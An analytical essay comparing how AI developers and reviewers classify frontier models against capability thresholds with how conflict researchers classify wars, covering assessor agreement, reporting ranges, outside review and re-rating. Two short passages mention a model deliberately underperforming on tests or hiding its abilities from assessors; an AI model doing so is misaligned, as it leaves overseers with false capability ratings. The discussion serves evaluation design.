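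Companies and lawmakers also mean different things by serious harm. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's law calls a risk catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI only 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance and noted that the company doesn't explicitly connect its thresholds to its definition of severe harm.

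### Where the comparison is weak

UCDP counts deaths that have occurred, while a capability threshold usually concerns what someone could do with a model, which may never happen. If a company puts strong safeguards on a model and no attack follows, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. Better sources can correct a death toll years later, but years without an attack can't show which explanation is right. The EU's computing threshold mostly avoids this problem, because engineers can check their estimate of the computing used against the finished training run.

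Conflict scales also cover far more cases than AI capability levels do. HIIK followed 359 conflicts in 2025 and rates violence by region and month, while a developer makes a handful of determinations a year. Someone studying a worldwide trend can tolerate a few wrong region-months, but a model's safeguards may depend on a single determination. Having so few cases also makes agreement between assessors hard to measure. If two assessors separately rate six models and agree on five, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true rate of agreement runs from about 36 percent to almost 100 percent.

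A developer that rates its own model below a threshold avoids the cost of safeguards and may be able to release the model sooner. HIIK has no similar motive, since it saves no money by rating a war as a limited war. Developers don't always act on this incentive; OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. But anyone reading a developer's low rating has to consider whether the incentive influenced it.

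A model may also behave differently because someone is testing it. Governments and rebels hide deaths, but coding a conflict doesn't change how many people died. If a model deliberately does badly on a test, every assessor who reads the results may agree on a level that is too low.

Mistakes about AI can also be harder to reverse. UCDP only had to edit a dataset in 2023 to reclassify Rwanda's 1997 conflict as a war. A developer can restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply a model's expected harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases it. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service and lower for restricted access, and it can be higher for open weights. If it were 0.2 for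 restricted access and 2 for open weights, the same model's expected harm would be ten times as high with open weights as with restricted access.

How much doubt a developer should accept depends on how bad each error would be. Suppose that missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, and that p is the probability that the model is above the threshold. The developer should treat the model as above the threshold whenever 20p is greater than 1 − p, or p is more than 1/21 (about 5 percent). If the two errors were equally bad, the cutoff would be 50 percent.

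### How far AI assessors agree

The most detailed figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises governments. In 2021 it asked 11 computer scientists whether the AI of the time could answer each question in an adult literacy and numeracy test. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning later rated the numeracy questions too. *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* reports how often the experts agreed, leaving out "maybe" and "don't know" answers.

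| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 11 | 15 |
| Questions | 57 | 56 |
| More than half agreed | 54 | 53 |
| At least two-thirds agreed | 48 | 18 |
| At least two-thirds agreed, with hesitant answers counting for less | 30 | 3 |

In numeracy, five experts gave AI average ratings between 0 and 20 percent, and four gave it between 80 and 100 percent. Yet only 12 percent of numeracy ratings were "maybe" or "don't know", compared with 20 percent in literacy, so asking the experts how sure they were would not have revealed how much they disagreed.

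Much of the disagreement arose because the experts understood the task differently. One question required calculating a salesperson's travel expenses from a mileage log. Some experts considered whether a system trained on similar tables could answer it, and gave high ratings. Others considered whether a single system could answer every question in the test, as the instructions specified, and gave low ratings. The OECD gave the four specialists more information and examples, but their overall results were similar to the first group's.

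Baret, Révai and colleagues reviewed the OECD's studies and describe kappa as generally low. In discussion, the experts mostly agreed on how to describe what AI could do, even when their numerical ratings differed. The project then began to rely more on existing test results.

In 2025 the OECD released its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales with five levels each. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes a core group of 30 experts and a review by 25 researchers. That process can improve a scale, but it doesn't measure whether two experts rating the same system separately would choose the same level.

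The percentages from 2021 probably don't apply to today's models, let alone to biological weapons. But the cause of the disagreement could easily recur. Evaluators who disagree about what counts as a "hardened" target are also answering different questions under the same rule.

Anthropic's survey of 16 staff is closer to a real determination. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that five of the 16 had at first given answers that implied more risk. After Anthropic contacted those five, four put the chance below 50 percent and one never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no".

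The first answers therefore split 11 to 5. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could push the result in one direction. UCDP's extra searches on cases just below 25 deaths have a similar effect. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the people it followed up with, but METR had only summaries of the conversations.

The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Even if everyone chooses that answer, a developer can't learn whether the chance is below 5 percent. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated research. It was less sure that Anthropic's July models were below the research threshold.

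Some assessors are consistently stricter than others. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of how experts rated AI responses about mental health, one expert gave a higher score than another in 52 percent of comparisons and a lower score in 15 percent. Like the two neurologists, the two experts seem to have applied different standards. According to the study, an average of such ratings may reflect a standard that none of the experts holds.

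No developer appears to have published a test in which several assessors separately applied one of its thresholds to the same evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, illustrates how to report an expert panel with an invented example, in which eight biosecurity experts agree after three rounds that scores above 65 percent are highly concerning. The example is not evidence that real experts would agree.

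### Publishing a range with the level

UCDP publishes low, best and high estimates of a conflict's death toll, so readers can see when the toll could be on either side of a threshold. An AI developer could likewise publish its central estimate, its range and every level that the range covers. METR already gives a central estimate and a range for Anthropic's research pace, which it puts at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The company frameworks don't appear to require this kind of reporting.

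Other researchers have argued more generally for reporting ranges. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports the distribution of their estimates instead of a consensus, because a single category would hide the experts' uncertainty.

The framework also needs a rule for which level applies when a range spans a threshold. Under UCDP's rule of using the best estimate, METR's 1.9 would be below a threshold of 2, but using the upper end of the range would put it above. By analogy with the earlier calculation, the upper end is better when missing a dangerous model is much worse than a false alarm. The developer should choose the rule before it makes the estimate, because otherwise it could pick the rule that gives the level it prefers.

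One cost is that a precise range may reveal something useful to competitors. A deeper difficulty is that many thresholds contain no number. Assessors could give the probability that a model meets the wording, but that may look more exact than it is. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm from each kind of cyberattack like this:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

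They describe their inputs as illustrative. Even their $500 billion estimate of the world's yearly cybercrime damage has a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A range that wide may not help anyone choose a level, even if it is accurate.

### Separate ratings before discussion

Demarest and Langer suggest testing coder agreement on a small sample of conflict data. A developer has too few models to do the same, but it could add older models and invented cases like those V-Dem gives its country experts. Three assessors might each rate 10 past models and 20 invented cases, recording their levels and reasons before discussing them. Thirty cases would be enough to notice if one assessor is much stricter than the others.

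This design is an inference from conflict research. Anterola and colleagues propose a related procedure, called IDEA, for the numbers in their harm model. Experts estimate alone, discuss their estimates, and then estimate alone again. The OECD's experts never went back to the survey to revise their ratings, which suggests holding the second round during the meeting.

Current reviews are less independent than this. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to state whether they disagree with its main claims, but the reviewers read the company's conclusion first. AISI likewise knew OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra.

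Finding enough experts would be difficult. Baret and colleagues report that the OECD approached 170 experienced computer scientists for one study and that only 18 completed the survey, although it offered some of them €800. Assessors of dangerous capabilities would also need access to secret evidence, often just before a release.

Assessors who agree on a model's capability level could still all be wrong. If they all read the same transcripts of a model that was hiding its abilities, their agreement would make a false result look more reliable. At least some of them should therefore run their own tests.

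### A public list of unclear cases

UCDP's list of unclear cases records which criterion is in doubt, and Kreutz could use it to question the usual history of the 1980s. A similar list for AI might have entries like these:

| Model | Threshold | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | help with known biological weapons | whether high test scores mean real help |
| Anthropic's July 2026 models | doubled pace of AI progress | the pace and how much of it AI caused |
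| GPT-5.3-Codex | long-range autonomy | whether proxy tests can rule it out |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | what counts as "many" and "hardened" |
| Gemini 3 Pro | critical level for cyberattacks | how much cheaper it makes an attack |

Developers and outside reviewers have already published most of these doubts, but in separate documents, and no shared list appears to exist. The idea of a shared list is inferred from UCDP's practice.

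Such a list could also expose gaps in the thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that companies often leave it unclear whether they are assessing a model used by a novice or an expert. It also criticises frameworks that compare a new model with existing AI, which can make a risk seem acceptable because earlier models already pose it. Google DeepMind avoids this problem in its misuse thresholds by comparing its models with a world without generative AI.

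The list would be useful even when precautionary classification means the safeguards already apply, because the label alone can mislead readers, as when the opening summary for Mythos 5.1 left out Anthropic's doubt. A more serious concern than redundancy is that attackers would learn from the list which models to try, so the entries might have to omit details of the tests.

A developer could also use the list to put off an unwelcome determination. If frameworks left unclear cases out, as UCDP's main dataset does, doubtful models could go without safeguards. It would be safer to follow the Colombian court's approach to doubtful victims and apply the safeguards until someone resolves the doubt.

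### Different conditions for moving up and down

Under HIIK's yearly rule, the death toll needed to raise a conflict by a level is three times the toll below which it can drop back. An AI framework could similarly place a model above a threshold if it scores 80 or more on some test, and move it back down only if it later scores below 70. Suppose scores vary around a model's true ability with a standard deviation of 5. A model with a true ability of 80 then has a 50 percent chance of scoring below 80 on a retest, but only about a 2 percent chance of falling below 70.

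This would keep safeguards from switching on and off because of small variations in test results. It goes further than HIIK's rule, which ignores the previous year's level. It is an inference, and no company framework appears to have adopted it. The EU's six-month wait before a provider can ask for a reassessment is a weaker version.

Setting separate conditions for lowering a level has fewer uses in AI than in conflict research. Fighting dies down, but a finished model doesn't usually lose abilities, and its successors are often stronger. The main reason to lower a model's level would be new evidence that a precautionary classification was unnecessary. Separate conditions would delay that correction, and the safeguards would hinder legitimate researchers for longer.

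These rules could also be unfair if applied to a company's whole series of models. Two companies might each have a new model that scores 75, but only the company whose previous model scored 82 would need the stronger safeguards. Applying the rules only to repeated tests of the same model would avoid this.

### Applying a new definition to old models

When UCDP dropped its "intermediate" level, it kept the information users needed to reconstruct that level. HIIK's 2011 revision was harder to interpret, because the new method may have contributed to that year's record number of wars. An AI developer that changes a threshold could avoid this confusion by rating its last three models under both the old and the new wording. That would take only six ratings, some of which the developer would already have made.

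Anthropic's research threshold, which has had three wordings in 2026, is an obvious candidate. Another is Google DeepMind's biological alert, which Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached but the generally stronger Gemini 3 Pro did not. Readers could then see how much of each result came from the new rule.

Anthropic does some of this already. Its policy has a public changelog, and its Risk Reports must discuss changes in safeguards and some earlier decisions to use models internally. But the policy doesn't require new ratings for old models. The suggestion to re-rate them is inferred from how conflict researchers revise their data.

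A company could reasonably object that relabeling a retired model makes nobody safer and that its staff should be testing the next model instead. The old evidence may also be insufficient to rate the model against the new threshold. For example, a trial of whether a model helps a team of experts may not show whether it could replace one of them. The company could then record the old model's level as unclear. Re-rating old models is most worthwhile when a company changes a threshold shortly before rating a model that is close to it.

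### Separating the measurer from the developer

For its old list, the World Bank used death counts from UCDP and ACLED, and decided itself which countries to list and what to do about them. Measurement and decisions could be separate for AI too, with an outside body determining a model's level and the developer or a regulator deciding whether to release it.

Others, including Anthropic, have already proposed versions of this. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit, with an oversight body to enforce them later.

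Some outside assessment already happens. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's policy excludes outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. But its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

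The law mostly leaves the first classification to developers as well. As *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows, California requires large developers to define and assess their own thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets companies that sign it define their own risk levels, as long as the levels are measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

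Outside review can be slow. METR began its official review of Anthropic's February report on 6 March and published the review on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Reviewers may also need the developer's permission to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it did not, and it made no redactions. METR wants Anthropic's control over future reviews to be limited to redacting sensitive information.

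An independent body could also be biased toward rating models too high if it expected blame for missing a dangerous model but none for blocking useful research. It would also know less about a model than the people who built it. Publishing the evidence would let others check for bias in either direction. But detailed results on biological weapons or cyberattacks could help attackers, so some of the checking would have to stay private.
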